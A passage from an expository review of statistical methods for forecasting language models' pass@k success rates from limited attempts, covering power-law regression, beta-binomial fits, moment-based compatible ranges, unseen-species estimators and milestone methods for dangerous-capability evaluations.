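For a curve that rises towards 1, both constants are negative. Later papers usually write the same curve with positive constants, as −log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b). Brown and colleagues describe the fits as good for most models and tasks, though less exact than the scaling laws for training, and clearly poor for the smaller Llama model on MiniF2F-MATH. They measured the fit on curves they had already observed, so their results don't show whether the same form can predict an unobserved part of a curve.

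### Forecasting by regression

To forecast with this form, an evaluator estimates pass@k for every k from 1 to n and takes the logarithm of −log(pass@k). If the power law holds, these values lie on a straight line when plotted against log k:

log(−log(pass@k)) = log a − b × log k.

A least-squares fit gives a and b, and the evaluator extends the line to the k of interest.

This works very well under favourable conditions. Suppose the evaluator knows the exact pass@1 (33.3%) and pass@10 (73.0%) for the Beta(0.5, 1) set. A line through those two points has b = 0.54 and predicts 91.4% at k = 100 and 97.4% at k = 1,000. The true values are 91.2% and 97.2%.

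Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticize the method in the preprint *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, but they state its formula differently. They make −log(pass@k) a straight line in log k, so pass@k is a power of k and grows without limit. Fitted through the same two points, their formula predicts a pass@100 of 160%. They report that regression often predicted impossible rates above 1, which they capped at 1 before calculating its error. Their formula can produce such predictions, but the one in Brown and colleagues can't, because it stays below 1 whenever a is negative. Their regression results are therefore weak evidence against the original curve.

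But their statistical objections apply to both versions. A regression treats its points as separate measurements, but on a single task every estimate from pass@1 to pass@n comes from one number, the count of successes. Ordinary least squares also assumes all the points are equally uncertain. For a task with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the standard error of the estimate is one percentage point at k = 1 and 48 points at k = 100. Averaging over tasks reduces both errors but leaves them unequal. These two faults waste information and make the usual error bars invalid.

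The fit could also be wrong even with perfect measurements, because the curve may not follow a power law at all, or may follow one only at values of k larger than the evaluator can sample. Kazdan and colleagues give the example of a failure rate that is the sum of two power laws, one large and falling quickly, the other small and falling slowly. A regression at small k fits the first term and misses the second, which is all that remains at large k.

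In one example mixture, nine tenths of the tasks have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest follow a Beta(0.1, 1) distribution, which puts most of them very close to zero. The exact values are 46% for pass@1 and 84% for pass@10. Fitting the original form used by Brown and colleagues to these two values gives a predicted pass@1,000 of 99.2%, but the true value is 95.1%. About six times as many tasks remain unsolved as predicted, and measuring pass@10 more precisely would not correct the error, because the fitted values are already exact.

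### Fitting the difficulty distribution

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed estimating how the success probability p is distributed across tasks and calculating the pass@k curve from that distribution. Tasks with no successes in n attempts complicate the estimate, because their observed rate is zero but their true p could be anything from zero to somewhat above 1/n. They therefore divided the range of p into bins, with the lowest running from zero to 1/n, and counted the tasks whose observed rates fell into each. They then chose the beta distribution whose predicted share in each bin best matched the counts. They also rescaled the distribution to end at a maximum below 1, because on many benchmarks even the easiest task had a p of only 0.1 or 0.01.

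They report that, on simulated data with a known exponent b, this discretised fit estimated b with about a tenth of the regression's relative error. They estimate that the regression would have needed 100 to 10,000 times as much compute to be as accurate. The two methods gave similar exponents when fitted to all the available real data. But the exponent describes only how fast the failure rate falls at large k, and they did not use the method to forecast pass@k beyond the number of attempts they had.

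Kazdan and colleagues extended it to do so and found that it consistently underestimated success at large k. In a test on success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it put too many tasks near zero. The method also treats each observed rate as the task's true p, ignoring chance variation in the count.

They replaced the bins with the beta-binomial model, which allows for this kind of luck. If p follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the chance that a task with n attempts yields s successes is

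P(s) = C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β)/B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, a standard integral that statistical software can evaluate. The method multiplies these chances over all the tasks and finds the α and β that make the product as large as possible. The forecast for any k is then

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β).

At large k, the failure rate falls as k^(−α), so a small α means that many tasks are very hard and the failure rate will fall slowly as k increases.

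Fitting a curve can give an accurate forecast from few attempts, but a single attempt can change that forecast considerably. In a small example, a model makes two attempts at each of fifteen tasks. It fails twice on eight of them, succeeds once on four and succeeds twice on three. A beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 1 predicts exactly these proportions, so the fit recovers the second invented set from above and forecasts a pass@100 of 91% from only thirty attempts. If one attempt had failed instead of succeeding, so that one of the four tasks with a single success had none, the fitted α would be 0.27 and the forecast would be twelve points lower, at 79%.

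### Spending more attempts on the hard tasks

Since results at large k depend on the tasks with success probability p near zero, Kazdan and colleagues also changed how an evaluator divides attempts among tasks. Their procedure gives each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. Knowing whether an easy task has a p of 0.25 or 0.75 would barely improve the forecast, because the model will solve it within a few dozen attempts either way.

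Kazdan and colleagues support the idea with a calculation for a simpler estimator, the shortcut that puts s/n in place of p. If the evaluator knew each task's p, the number of attempts on that task should be proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k − 1). This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so for a forecast at k = 1,000, the tasks that should get the most attempts are those the model solves about once in 2,000 tries. They conjecture that a similar rule holds for their own estimator.

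Choosing tasks based on earlier results does not bias the beta-binomial likelihood, because each choice depends only on outcomes the evaluator has already recorded, and the formula allows n to differ between tasks. The regression cannot use such data in the same way because it requires the same number of attempts on every task.

The procedure's benefit varies with the task set. In a simulation with 100 tasks, half with p = 0.3 and half impossible, the true pass@k levels off at 50%. When attempts were spread evenly across tasks, the estimator could not tell impossible tasks from hard ones, so its pass@k forecasts were too high. The procedure's extra attempts on the unsolved half corrected this quickly. If nearly all the tasks are hard, the procedure can save few attempts on easy ones and performs about as well as even sampling.

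### Tests against 10,000 attempts per task

Kazdan and colleagues tested the forecasts on real models using Brown and colleagues' recorded attempts at MATH and CodeContests, and attempts to get past models' safeguards on prompts from AdvBench. Each task had 10,000 recorded attempts, from which they calculated reference values of pass@k to check the forecasts against. They gave each forecasting method a small part of this record. In the main comparison, each method received 10,000 attempts for the whole set, or roughly 80 per task, though elsewhere the preprint describes budgets of only 10 to 1,000 attempts.

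The beta-binomial fit with extra attempts on hard tasks came closest to the reference across the models and all three sets. For some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical miss was less than a third as large. Most of these results appear only in charts. The only table of errors is for simulated data. The simulation used 64 tasks, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a total of 256 attempts to forecast pass@k at k = 1,000. The square roots of the published mean squared errors give the typical miss in percentage points.

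| Method | Attempts spread evenly | Extra attempts on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Discretised beta fit | 17 | 5 |
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With four attempts per task, an error of less than half a point at k = 1,000 is impressive, but the test was easy. An even spread is itself a beta distribution, with α = β = 1, so the model had the right shape from the start, and the true pass@1,000 was 99.9%. The table shows that the beta-binomial likelihood fits a beta distribution much better than binning does, but not how far off the forecast would be if the true distribution had another shape.

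More attempts do not remove that risk. Kazdan and colleagues prove that as the budget grows, their estimate converges to the value given by the best-fitting beta distribution, which they acknowledge may differ from the true pass@k. The fifteen tasks above show how much a forecast can depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. If the model could never solve four ninths of a large set of tasks and had p = 0.6 on the rest, it would produce the same proportions of successes and failures as in those fifteen, but pass@100 would be 56% instead of 91%.

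With 10,000 attempts per task, Kazdan and colleagues could not measure success probabilities below about one in 10,000, and they note that leading developers need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude larger. They suggest that fitting power laws may become more practical for evaluators who can collect far more data. Their method also assumes that each attempt is independent of the others, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from each failure.

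### What pooling gains at small budgets

The beta-binomial fit pools information across tasks, and an evaluator can also use it to revise the estimate for each task. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2026, ICML workshop) studies estimators of this kind. These estimators fit a distribution to the whole set of tasks, then use it as the prior for each task and update it with that task's own results.

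In the example with two attempts per task, a task with two failures has an observed success rate of zero, so the shortcut would put its pass@k at zero for every k. If the prior is Beta(0.5, 1), two failures update it to Beta(0.5, 3). The expected p is then 14%, and the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is 84%, compared with 99.7% for a task with one success. The average over all fifteen tasks is again 91%, as expected.

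Pooling the tasks is useful for a forecast about the whole set but risky for a claim about one task, because the estimate for an unsolved task comes largely from the other tasks. Suppose a model fails a very dangerous task twice. The fit would make those failures look like bad luck if the evaluator had placed the task among a hundred routine ones, and like inability if the other hundred were nearly impossible. Either conclusion would rest on little evidence about the dangerous task itself. Pooling is justified only if, before testing, the evaluator had no reason to think that task harder or easier than the others.

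Verine and colleagues tested their estimators on the programming benchmarks CodeContests, HumanEval and MBPP. They also consider a zero-inflated version, which adds a group of tasks with p exactly zero to the beta distribution. An ordinary beta fit always predicts that pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, whereas the zero-inflated fit can level off below 1. They found the addition particularly informative when many tasks appeared to have p at or near zero. They also offer a diagnostic for whether more sampling is likely to help, but its interpretation depends on the fitted distribution being a fair approximation.

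The best figures for the size of the gain come from a related preprint, *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted a mixture of up to four beta distributions to 104 combinations of models and benchmarks, each with 80 recorded attempts per task. They used five attempts per task to predict two measures at k = 60: the average of pass@1 through pass@60, and the chance that all sixty attempts succeed. The shortcut's average error over the two measures was between 13 and 15 percentage points on every collection. The mixture reduced it to between 5 and 7 points on sets of about 30 to 50 mathematics problems, and to 1.4 points on 3,600 graduate-level questions.

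The larger set probably did best because it had many more tasks for estimating the distribution, though its models and difficulty also differed. A mixture's extra flexibility cannot explain this, since the selection rule chose a single beta distribution in every fit to that set. On the smaller sets, most of the improvement was in predicting sixty successes out of sixty. The mean error for the average of pass@1 through pass@k, at values of k beyond the number of attempts made, fell only from 3.2 points to 2.2 on one set and from 2.4 to 2.1 on the other.

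When k was no larger than the number of attempts, the unbiased estimator of Chen and colleagues was more accurate than the mixture in every comparison. Tironi and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimator for those values of k and the fitted mixture only for larger ones. A safety evaluator may need to forecast much further than from 5 attempts to 60, and a reference based on 80 attempts per task contains little information about success probabilities below one in a hundred.

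Their 95% confidence intervals at k = 60, based on five attempts at each of 30 problems, were 25 to 30 points wide and contained the reference value for all twenty models tested. This is reassuring but not a strict test, because the intervals allow for the chance that another 30 problems would have been harder or easier, while the reference came from the same 30 problems as the forecast. The intervals also take the shape of the distribution as given, so they do not cover error that arises if the true distribution is not close to a mixture of betas.

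### Borrowing a curve from another model

An evaluator with few queries to a foreign model could try to take the shape of its curve from a similar model that anyone can download. Brown and colleagues give some support for this. When they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k for models in one family, the curves had much the same shape and differed mainly by a sideways shift. Raising the share of solved tasks from one level to another required multiplying the number of attempts by about the same factor for each model. If the foreign model belonged to such a family, the evaluator would need only enough attempts to find the shift.

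However, the slope may change with training. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, Levi (2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve with algebra, in which training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network. Average failure falls as a power of k, and the exponent rises with the amount of training data until it reaches a limit set by how noisy the hardest examples are. Levi found similar behaviour in simulations and in two small experiments, one on images that people label inconsistently and one on school mathematics. This set-up compares a fixed prediction with k random targets, the reverse of ordinary pass@k, but Levi argues that the difference affects only constants, not the exponent.

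If language models behave the same way, an evaluator who reuses the slope from an earlier checkpoint will underestimate what the later one can do. Suppose a model fails on 60% of tasks after ten attempts each. With an exponent of 0.1 it would still fail on 38% after a thousand attempts, but with an exponent of 0.5 it would fail on only 6%.

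## What a fixed number of attempts leaves undetermined

Suppose a model makes one attempt at each task in a very large set and solves half of them. Every task might have a success probability of 0.5, or the model might always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest. The data are the same either way, but pass@10 is 99.9% in the first case and 50% in the second. Adding tasks would not distinguish the two cases, because the model would still solve half of them in both.

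A second attempt at each task would distinguish these cases. If every p is 0.5, the two attempts give different results on half the tasks, and if every p is 0 or 1, they never do. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives a similar example with coins. If a quarter of a large set of coins land heads twice and a quarter land tails twice, nearly all the coins must be close to fair, because any spread in their biases would make more coins land the same way twice.

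But the results of two attempts are rarely this conclusive. In the earlier example of fifteen tasks with two attempts each, the model failed twice on eight tasks, succeeded once on four and succeeded twice on three. Each of the following sets of tasks, whatever its size, would produce exactly those proportions.

| Attempts k | p = 0 on 4/9 of tasks, 0.6 on the rest | p follows Beta(0.5, 1) | p = 0.2 on 5/6 of tasks, 1 on the rest |
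|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 3 | 52% | 54% | 57% |
| 10 | 56% | 73% | 91% |
| 100 | 56% | 91% | over 99.9% |

The outer columns show the lowest and highest pass@k that a set with these proportions can have. Between them is the compatible range, which contains every pass@k that fits the counts when the evaluator assumes nothing about the shape of the curve. At k = 100, this range runs from 56% to almost 100%.

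### Why the counts run out of information

The jth moment of a set of success probabilities is the average of their jth powers, so the first moment is their ordinary average. The jth moment is also the chance that j attempts at a randomly chosen task would all succeed. An evaluator with n attempts per task can estimate that chance for any j up to n by checking how often j recorded attempts at the same task all succeeded. This method doesn't work for larger j because no task has more than n recorded attempts.

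Singh and Singh prove that the success counts determine nothing about the difficulty distribution beyond its first n moments. The binomial probability of s successes in n attempts is a polynomial of degree n in p, the chance of success on a single attempt. Averaging over tasks turns each power of p into a moment, so the expected share of tasks with each count depends only on the first n moments. Even an unlimited number of tasks therefore can't distinguish two difficulty distributions that share those moments.

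The failure rate R(k), which is 1 minus pass@k, depends on the first k moments. For k = 3,

R(3) = 1 − 3m₁ + 3m₂ − m₃,

where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the first three moments. All three sets in the table have m₁ = 1/3 and m₂ = 1/5, so R(3) = 0.6 − m₃. Two attempts per task cannot reveal m₃, which is 0.12 in the first set, 0.14 in the second and 0.17 in the third.

To complete the proof, Singh and Singh need two distributions with the same first n moments but different values of pass@k for every k above n. They start with success probabilities p spread evenly between 0 and 1, then add a small multiple of the Legendre polynomial of degree n + 1 to the density. The product of this polynomial with any polynomial of degree n or less averages to zero, so adding it doesn't change the probability of getting any given number of successes in n attempts. It does change pass@k, because its product with (1 −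 p)^k does not average to zero when k is above n.

In a few exceptional cases, only one distribution fits the counts, so the range shrinks to a single value. This happens in both cases in the opening example once the model has made two attempts per task.

Singh and Singh also show that the counts do not determine how a curve behaves at large k. With 64 attempts per task, success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 give the same expected counts as a carefully chosen set of 33 values. The failure rate for the even spread follows a power law, 1/(k + 1), while the rate for the 33 values eventually falls exponentially. At k = 10,000, the failure rate is about one in 10,000 for the even spread and less than one in ten million for the 33 values. Singh and Singh also give two smooth distributions that produce the same expected counts but have failure rates that follow power laws with exponents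 1 and 2. An exponent fitted to such counts therefore depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve.

### More tasks or more attempts

More tasks reduce the noise in the counts, but estimating another moment requires more attempts per task. If the evaluator made two attempts at each of fifteen million tasks instead of fifteen, they would know the proportions in the example very precisely, but pass@100 could still be anything from 56% to almost 100%. With a third attempt at each task and enough tasks, they could tell the three sets apart, because the model would succeed all three times on 12%, 14% or 17% of the tasks, depending on the set.

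*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) traces this problem to Frederic Lord's work on psychological tests in the 1960s. Lord wanted to know how ability was distributed among many people who had each answered only a few questions.

Tian and colleagues measure the error in such an estimate as the average distance the estimated probabilities would have to move to match the true ones. They prove that with t flips per coin, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4t), however many coins there are. Their own method comes within a constant factor of this limit, but their guarantee requires a number of coins that grows exponentially with t. Vinayak and colleagues show that choosing the distribution that makes the counts most likely, with no restriction on its shape, does equally well when t is small compared with the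 logarithm of the number of coins. Using each coin's observed rate instead gives an error of about 1/√t.

These results don't guarantee accurate pass@k forecasts, because average distance gives little weight to small differences near zero. Suppose an estimate puts a tenth of the tasks at p = 0 when their true p is 0.001. The average error is only 0.0001, far below the worst-case limit of about 0.004 for 64 attempts, but the forecast of pass@10,000 would be ten percentage points too low.

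### Ranges from a record of 10,000 attempts

To see how wide the range is for real models, Singh and Singh used the 10,000 attempts per task that Brown and colleagues published. They chose four combinations of model and task set and took each task's observed success rate as its true p. They then calculated the counts expected from 16 or 64 attempts at each of an unlimited number of such tasks, and found the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 consistent with those counts.

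| Task set and Llama 3 model | R(16) | R(1,000) from the full record | Compatible range, n = 16 | Compatible range, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 33.1% | 6.73% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.63% to 6.83% |
| MATH, 70B | 19.3% | 3.14% | 0.003% to 7.55% | 3.08% to 3.19% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.80% | 0.214% | 0.214% to 0.476% | 0.214% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 84.2% | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the highest possible failure rate at 1,000 attempts for the larger model on MATH is over 2,600 times the lowest, compared with about 1.5 times on CodeContests. Singh and Singh emphasise these ratios, but for an evaluator who cares about the share of tasks solved, the uncertainty is much larger on CodeContests, where pass@1,000 could be anywhere from 22% to 50%. For the larger model on MATH, it is between 92% and almost 100%, so most of the tasks are within reach in any case.

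With 64 attempts the ranges become very narrow, and on GSM8K the range has almost no width. The model's success rate was above 20% on every GSM8K task except one, which it solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. The model almost never fails 64 times in a row on a task with p above 0.2, so nearly all the tasks with no successes would be copies of the hard one. The share of tasks with exactly one success would then show how hard it was. The share with two would show whether all the hard tasks had the same p, just as pairs of flips show whether coins have the same bias.

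No real evaluator could use this information, because it comes from extremely rare success counts. In a population like this one, only about one task in 1,650 would be a hard task with exactly one success in 64 attempts, and about one in 40,000 would be a hard task with two. An evaluator with the actual 127 tasks would most likely see one task with no successes and could say only that its p was probably below about 5%. The task could be impossible, or the model could be almost certain to solve it within 1,000 attempts. The narrow ranges in the last column therefore assume unlimited tasks and are not error bars for a test of 127.

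On MATH, the hard tasks are more varied. Of the 128 problems, 23 have a p between 1/1,000 and 1/64 for the smaller model, and 8 do for the larger model. Tasks in this band matter for forecasting because 64 attempts often produce no success on them, while 1,000 usually produce at least one. Because p takes several different values within the band, the values are harder to separate using the moments, and a range of about 3% of the failure rate remains.

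The number of tasks in that band does not reliably indicate how wide the range is likely to be. Singh and Singh tested this on invented sets of 128 tasks, keeping the nine hardest tasks the same and changing only the success probabilities of the 119 easy ones. The relative width of the range varied by a factor of 28 with 16 attempts and by a factor of more than 10^16 with 64. The same moments describe both the easy and the hard tasks, so a varied group of easy tasks can leave less information about the hard ones.

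### Tasks that nobody has seen solved

Even 10,000 attempts per task do not determine the true value of pass@1,000. The larger Llama model failed every attempt at 87 of the 140 CodeContests tasks, and the figures above treat those tasks as impossible. Singh and Singh repeated the calculation with a standard correction that adds half a success and half a failure to each task's record. With this correction, a task with no successes in 10,000 attempts has an estimated p of about 0.00005, and the failure rate at k = 1,000 falls from 71.3% to 67.8%.

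The success probability p assumed for the unsolved tasks matters far more at larger k. The recorded attempts fit both p = 0 and p = 0.00005 well, but at k = 100,000 the 87 unsolved tasks would add 62 percentage points to the failure rate if each had p = 0, and only 0.4 points if each had p = 0.00005.

Singh and Singh used the corrected figures to test the beta-binomial model. They fitted it to the counts expected from 64 attempts per task and compared its forecast with the failure rate implied by the full record. The intervals in the table account for random variation in the 10,000 attempts but treat the set of tasks as fixed.

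| Task set and Llama 3 model | R(1,000) from the full record, with 95% interval | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.6% (6.0% to 7.1%) | 8.7% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 4.3% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.21% (0.09% to 0.38%) | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% |

On GSM8K, the forecast is less than 1/85 of the lower end of the interval. One very hard task among 127 has little influence on the fit, and a beta distribution that fits the other 126 puts almost no probability near zero, so the forecast is that practically every task will be solved.

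In terms of tasks solved, that error is only 0.2 percentage points. The other three forecasts are too low by one to four points, and a safety evaluator should worry more about underestimating what a model can do than overestimating it. The CodeContests forecast is much closer to the uncorrected 71.3%, but part of that agreement comes from treating the unsolved tasks as impossible.

### A bound that needs no curve

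An evaluator with a limited number of tasks can still bound R(k) without assuming a shape for the distribution of p across tasks. Let X = (1 − p)^n be the chance that all n attempts at a task fail. The average of X over the tasks is R(n), the expected share of tasks with no successes in n attempts. The chance that k attempts all fail is X^(k/n).

For k larger than n, X^(k/n) is at most X because X lies between 0 and 1. So R(k) is at most R(n), which means that extra attempts cannot make the model solve fewer tasks. Singh and Singh derive a lower bound from Jensen's inequality: when a curve bends upward, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. X^(k/n) is such a curve, so R(k) is at least R(n)^(k/n), with equality when every task has the same p.

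The evaluator does not know R(n) exactly, but can count the tasks with no successes and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval from a to b for their true share. Then, with the same confidence,

a^(k/n) ≤ R(k) ≤ b.

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks and sees no success on 20 of them. The 95% interval for the share of tasks with no successes is 12.7% to 29.2%. Squaring the lower end gives 1.6%, so pass@200 is between 71% and 98%. For pass@1,000, raising the lower end to the tenth power gives about one in a billion, so the range is 71% to practically 100%.

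Singh and Singh simulated 20,000 evaluations for each of their four cases, with 16 attempts per task and k = 1,000. The interval contained the true failure rate every time, but it was very wide. For the smaller model on MATH, its typical upper end was 42% and its lower end began with 37 zeros after the decimal point. Such an interval supports the claim that the model can solve at least 58% of the tasks within 1,000 attempts, but it gives no useful limit on how many more the model might solve.

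The bound is much more useful when the model has solved nothing. If all n attempts fail on all N tasks, the one-sided 95% value of a is 0.05^(1/N), and the bound becomes

pass@k ≤ 1 − 0.05^(k/(nN)).

With N = 1, this is the earlier limit for a single task. With 50 tasks and 100 failed attempts at each, average pass@100 is at most 5.8% and average pass@1,000 is at most 45%. For a single task with 100 failed attempts, the limits are 95% and almost 100%. The tighter bound applies only to the average over the population from which the evaluator randomly drew the 50 tasks, so an individual task in that population could still be easy for the model.

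Evaluators have no ready-made method for finding a range between this crude bound and the narrower ranges in the earlier table. They cannot put their observed counts directly into the range calculation, because chance often produces proportions that no distribution of task difficulty would give in expectation. If a model made two attempts at each of fifteen tasks and succeeded exactly once on every task, no set of success probabilities would fit, since even at p = 0.5 only half the tasks would be expected to split that way. Singh and Singh propose collecting every set of expected proportions that the data cannot rule out and combining their ranges, but they have not implemented this.

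### Labelled tasks and linked attempts

The result about moments concerns pooled counts, where the evaluator knows only how many tasks had each number of successes and treats the tasks as random draws from a larger population. On a fixed benchmark, the evaluator also knows which task produced each count. Singh and Singh acknowledge that this removes the ambiguity in principle. In the opening example, an evaluator who repeated the whole one-attempt test would soon notice if the model solved the same half of the tasks every time.

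But repeating the test requires more attempts. With only the original data, an evaluator who has labels can bound each task's p separately, but after 16 failures the one-sided upper limit is still 17%. Those failures are consistent both with p = 0 and with a p high enough that 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a success. Labels are still valuable when the claim is about one dangerous task, because the evaluator can direct further attempts to it.

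The argument also requires attempts at a task to be independent, with the same p each time. Otherwise the binomial formula fails and the counts no longer give the moments. Kazdan and colleagues give extra attempts to the hardest tasks, which makes the number of attempts depend on earlier results instead of being fixed in advance. The extra attempts provide more information about those tasks, but an assumption is still needed when k is large enough.

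### Butterflies not yet caught

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, recount that Fisher found an answer and that I. J. Good and George Toulmin later improved on it. Their formula predicts 75 new species:

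118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75.

One version of this problem closely matches repeated sampling. Each species corresponds to a task, each round of trapping to one attempt at every task, and catching a species to solving that task. The main difference is that an evaluator knows how many tasks remain unsolved, but Corbet could not know how many species he had missed.

Good and Toulmin's formula can give accurate short extrapolations without assuming a curve. For the Beta(0.5, 1) set, 100 attempts per task give an expected pass@100 of 91.2%. Adding the expected share of tasks with one success, subtracting the share with two, and continuing to alternate in this way predicts a pass@200 of 93.5%. The true value is 93.7%. This is consistent with the argument about moments, because the range of compatible values has some width as soon as k exceeds n but can be very narrow at first.

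The formula becomes unstable when the total sample is more than twice the original. To predict how many new species would appear in t times as many additional samples, it multiplies the number of species seen i times by t^i, which grows exponentially with i when t is above 1. Orlitsky and colleagues reduce the weight of the later terms and prove that their predictions work for t up to roughly the logarithm of the original sample size. They also prove that no method can extend this range by more than a constant factor for every possible distribution. Increasing the original sample from 10,000 to a million would raise the largest workable t by only about half.

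Their guarantee is weaker than it sounds for a small benchmark. For repeated attempts at tasks, it measures error as a fraction of the successes expected in the new attempts. If a model succeeds 30% of the time on average across 128 tasks, another 1,000 attempts at each would produce about 38,000 successes. An error of 1% would be about 380, which is more than the number of tasks.

Orlitsky and colleagues distinguish this problem from estimating the total number of species, which is impossible without further assumptions because any number of very rare species could remain unseen. Likewise, sampling alone cannot show how many tasks a model could ever solve. An evaluator would also need an assumption, such as that every solvable task has a p of at least one in 10,000.

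*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) gives improved estimators and prediction intervals but is subject to the same logarithmic limit. To predict further ahead, Eriksson assumes the frequencies of rare species follow a power law. Researchers who extrapolate pass@k curves make a similar assumption about hard tasks.

### What a successful forecast is evidence for

People who fit curves can reply that the compatible range is too pessimistic, because it treats every distribution that fits the counts equally. With 16 attempts per task, the distributions at the ends of the range each consist of only nine different success probabilities, one of which is exactly 0 or exactly 1. Few real benchmarks look like that. Kazdan and colleagues also tested their forecasts against attempts they had not used in the fit, and the beta-binomial model predicted them better than the alternatives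 did.

Singh and Singh accept that such tests are evidence for a forecast, which seems right. If a simple curve keeps predicting unseen results, the difficulty distributions in those cases probably resemble the assumed one. But some real task sets are hard to forecast. On GSM8K, one isolated hard task was enough to make the forecast of the failure rate inaccurate, and on CodeContests the answer depends on 87 tasks that the model may or may not be able to solve.

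An evaluator can run a small version of the test on a foreign model by making 64 attempts per task, fitting the curve to 16 of those attempts, and comparing its prediction for pass@64 with the value that the unbiased estimator of Chen and colleagues gives directly. A good prediction would support extrapolating by a factor of four on those tasks. It would give weaker support for extrapolating from 64 attempts to 1,000, because the tasks that decide the result at 1,000 may not have produced a success yet. The 10,000-attempt records cover that range, but they come from other models working on mathematics, programming and jailbreaking prompts. To rely on them, the evaluator has to argue that dangerous tasks vary in difficulty for the foreign model in much the same way.

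Singh and Singh recommend reporting direct estimates, compatible ranges and fitted forecasts separately. For the smaller Llama model on MATH with 16 attempts per task, the direct estimate would be a pass@16 of 67%, and the compatible range for pass@1,000 would be 83% to 99.9%. Any single figure in that range would be a forecast, and the evaluator should publish it with the assumed distribution and a record of how well that distribution predicted attempts left out of the fit.

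## Estimating success rates too small to observe

After 1,000 failed attempts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on a task's success probability. Lowering that bound to three in a million would take a million failures, which is impractical if each attempt lasts several hours. Researchers have therefore estimated or bounded very small rates indirectly, by multiplying the separately measured success rates of a task's steps, extrapolating from the prompts that come closest to working, or calculating bounds from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. Multiplying and extrapolating depend on assumptions that can't be fully checked against the data, and the calculated bounds need access that a foreign evaluator usually lacks.

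### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task has ten steps that a model must pass in order, and it passes each one half the time. It then completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts:

p = P₁ × P₂ × … × P₁₀ = (1/2)^10 = 1/1,024,

where each P is the chance of passing a step once the model has passed all the steps before it. An evaluator who made 100 complete attempts would have only a 9% chance of seeing a success. But 100 attempts at each step would give ten rates near one half, and the standard error of their product would be about a third of the true value. Complete attempts would match that precision only after about 9,800 runs. Most of those runs would end within the first few steps, but together they would still involve about twenty times as many step attempts.

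Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) and called the steps milestones. To test a later milestone, they used a human-written solution to set up the state the model would be in if it had completed the earlier ones. An outside evaluator can do the same with an ordinary account if they run the tools themselves and the service accepts a prepared conversation history. They may not be able to restore a state exactly if the service hides part of the model's reasoning.

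This method can give very low upper limits. In one test with four milestones, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. The preprint *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) says that Phuong and colleagues reported a 97.5% upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one attempt. Forty failed attempts at the complete task would have given a limit of about 9%. Nearly all of the difference between the two limits comes from assuming that the four milestone probabilities multiply.

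### Why the product is usually too low

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues checked the milestone method against direct counts. They proved that, with as many attempts at each milestone as at the whole task, the product of the milestone success rates varies less from test to test than the success rate of complete attempts. They then gave GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 ten tasks, such as running code or solving a chain of puzzles, each with two to eight milestones. For each task they made 100 complete attempts and 100 attempts at each milestone, starting each later milestone from one of the model's own successful runs at the previous one.

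The observed success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on just one of the ten tasks when the model had to get every milestone right, in order, for a complete attempt to count as a success. When only the final answer counted, which is all an attacker would care about, the observed rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone estimate was too low on all ten. The table shows five of the tasks, scored by final answer, and includes estimates from the expert-assisted method described below.

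| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit from milestones | Expert-assisted estimate | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a program twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Puzzles hidden in folders | 39% | 48% | 0.4% | 79% |
| Calculating gas volumes | 56% | 65% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Squaring a Fibonacci number | 25% | 33% | 1.7% | 29% |
| Repeated doubling | 95% | 97% | 0.4% | 96% |

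A few of the seven misses were narrow and could be due to chance, because 100 attempts measure a success rate only to within several percentage points. The first row is harder to explain by chance, because the observed rate was ten times the upper limit. If the true rate had been at that limit, three or more successes in 100 attempts would have happened less than 1% of the time. This row is also the only rare success in the set, so it is the closest to the cases for which an evaluator would need the method.

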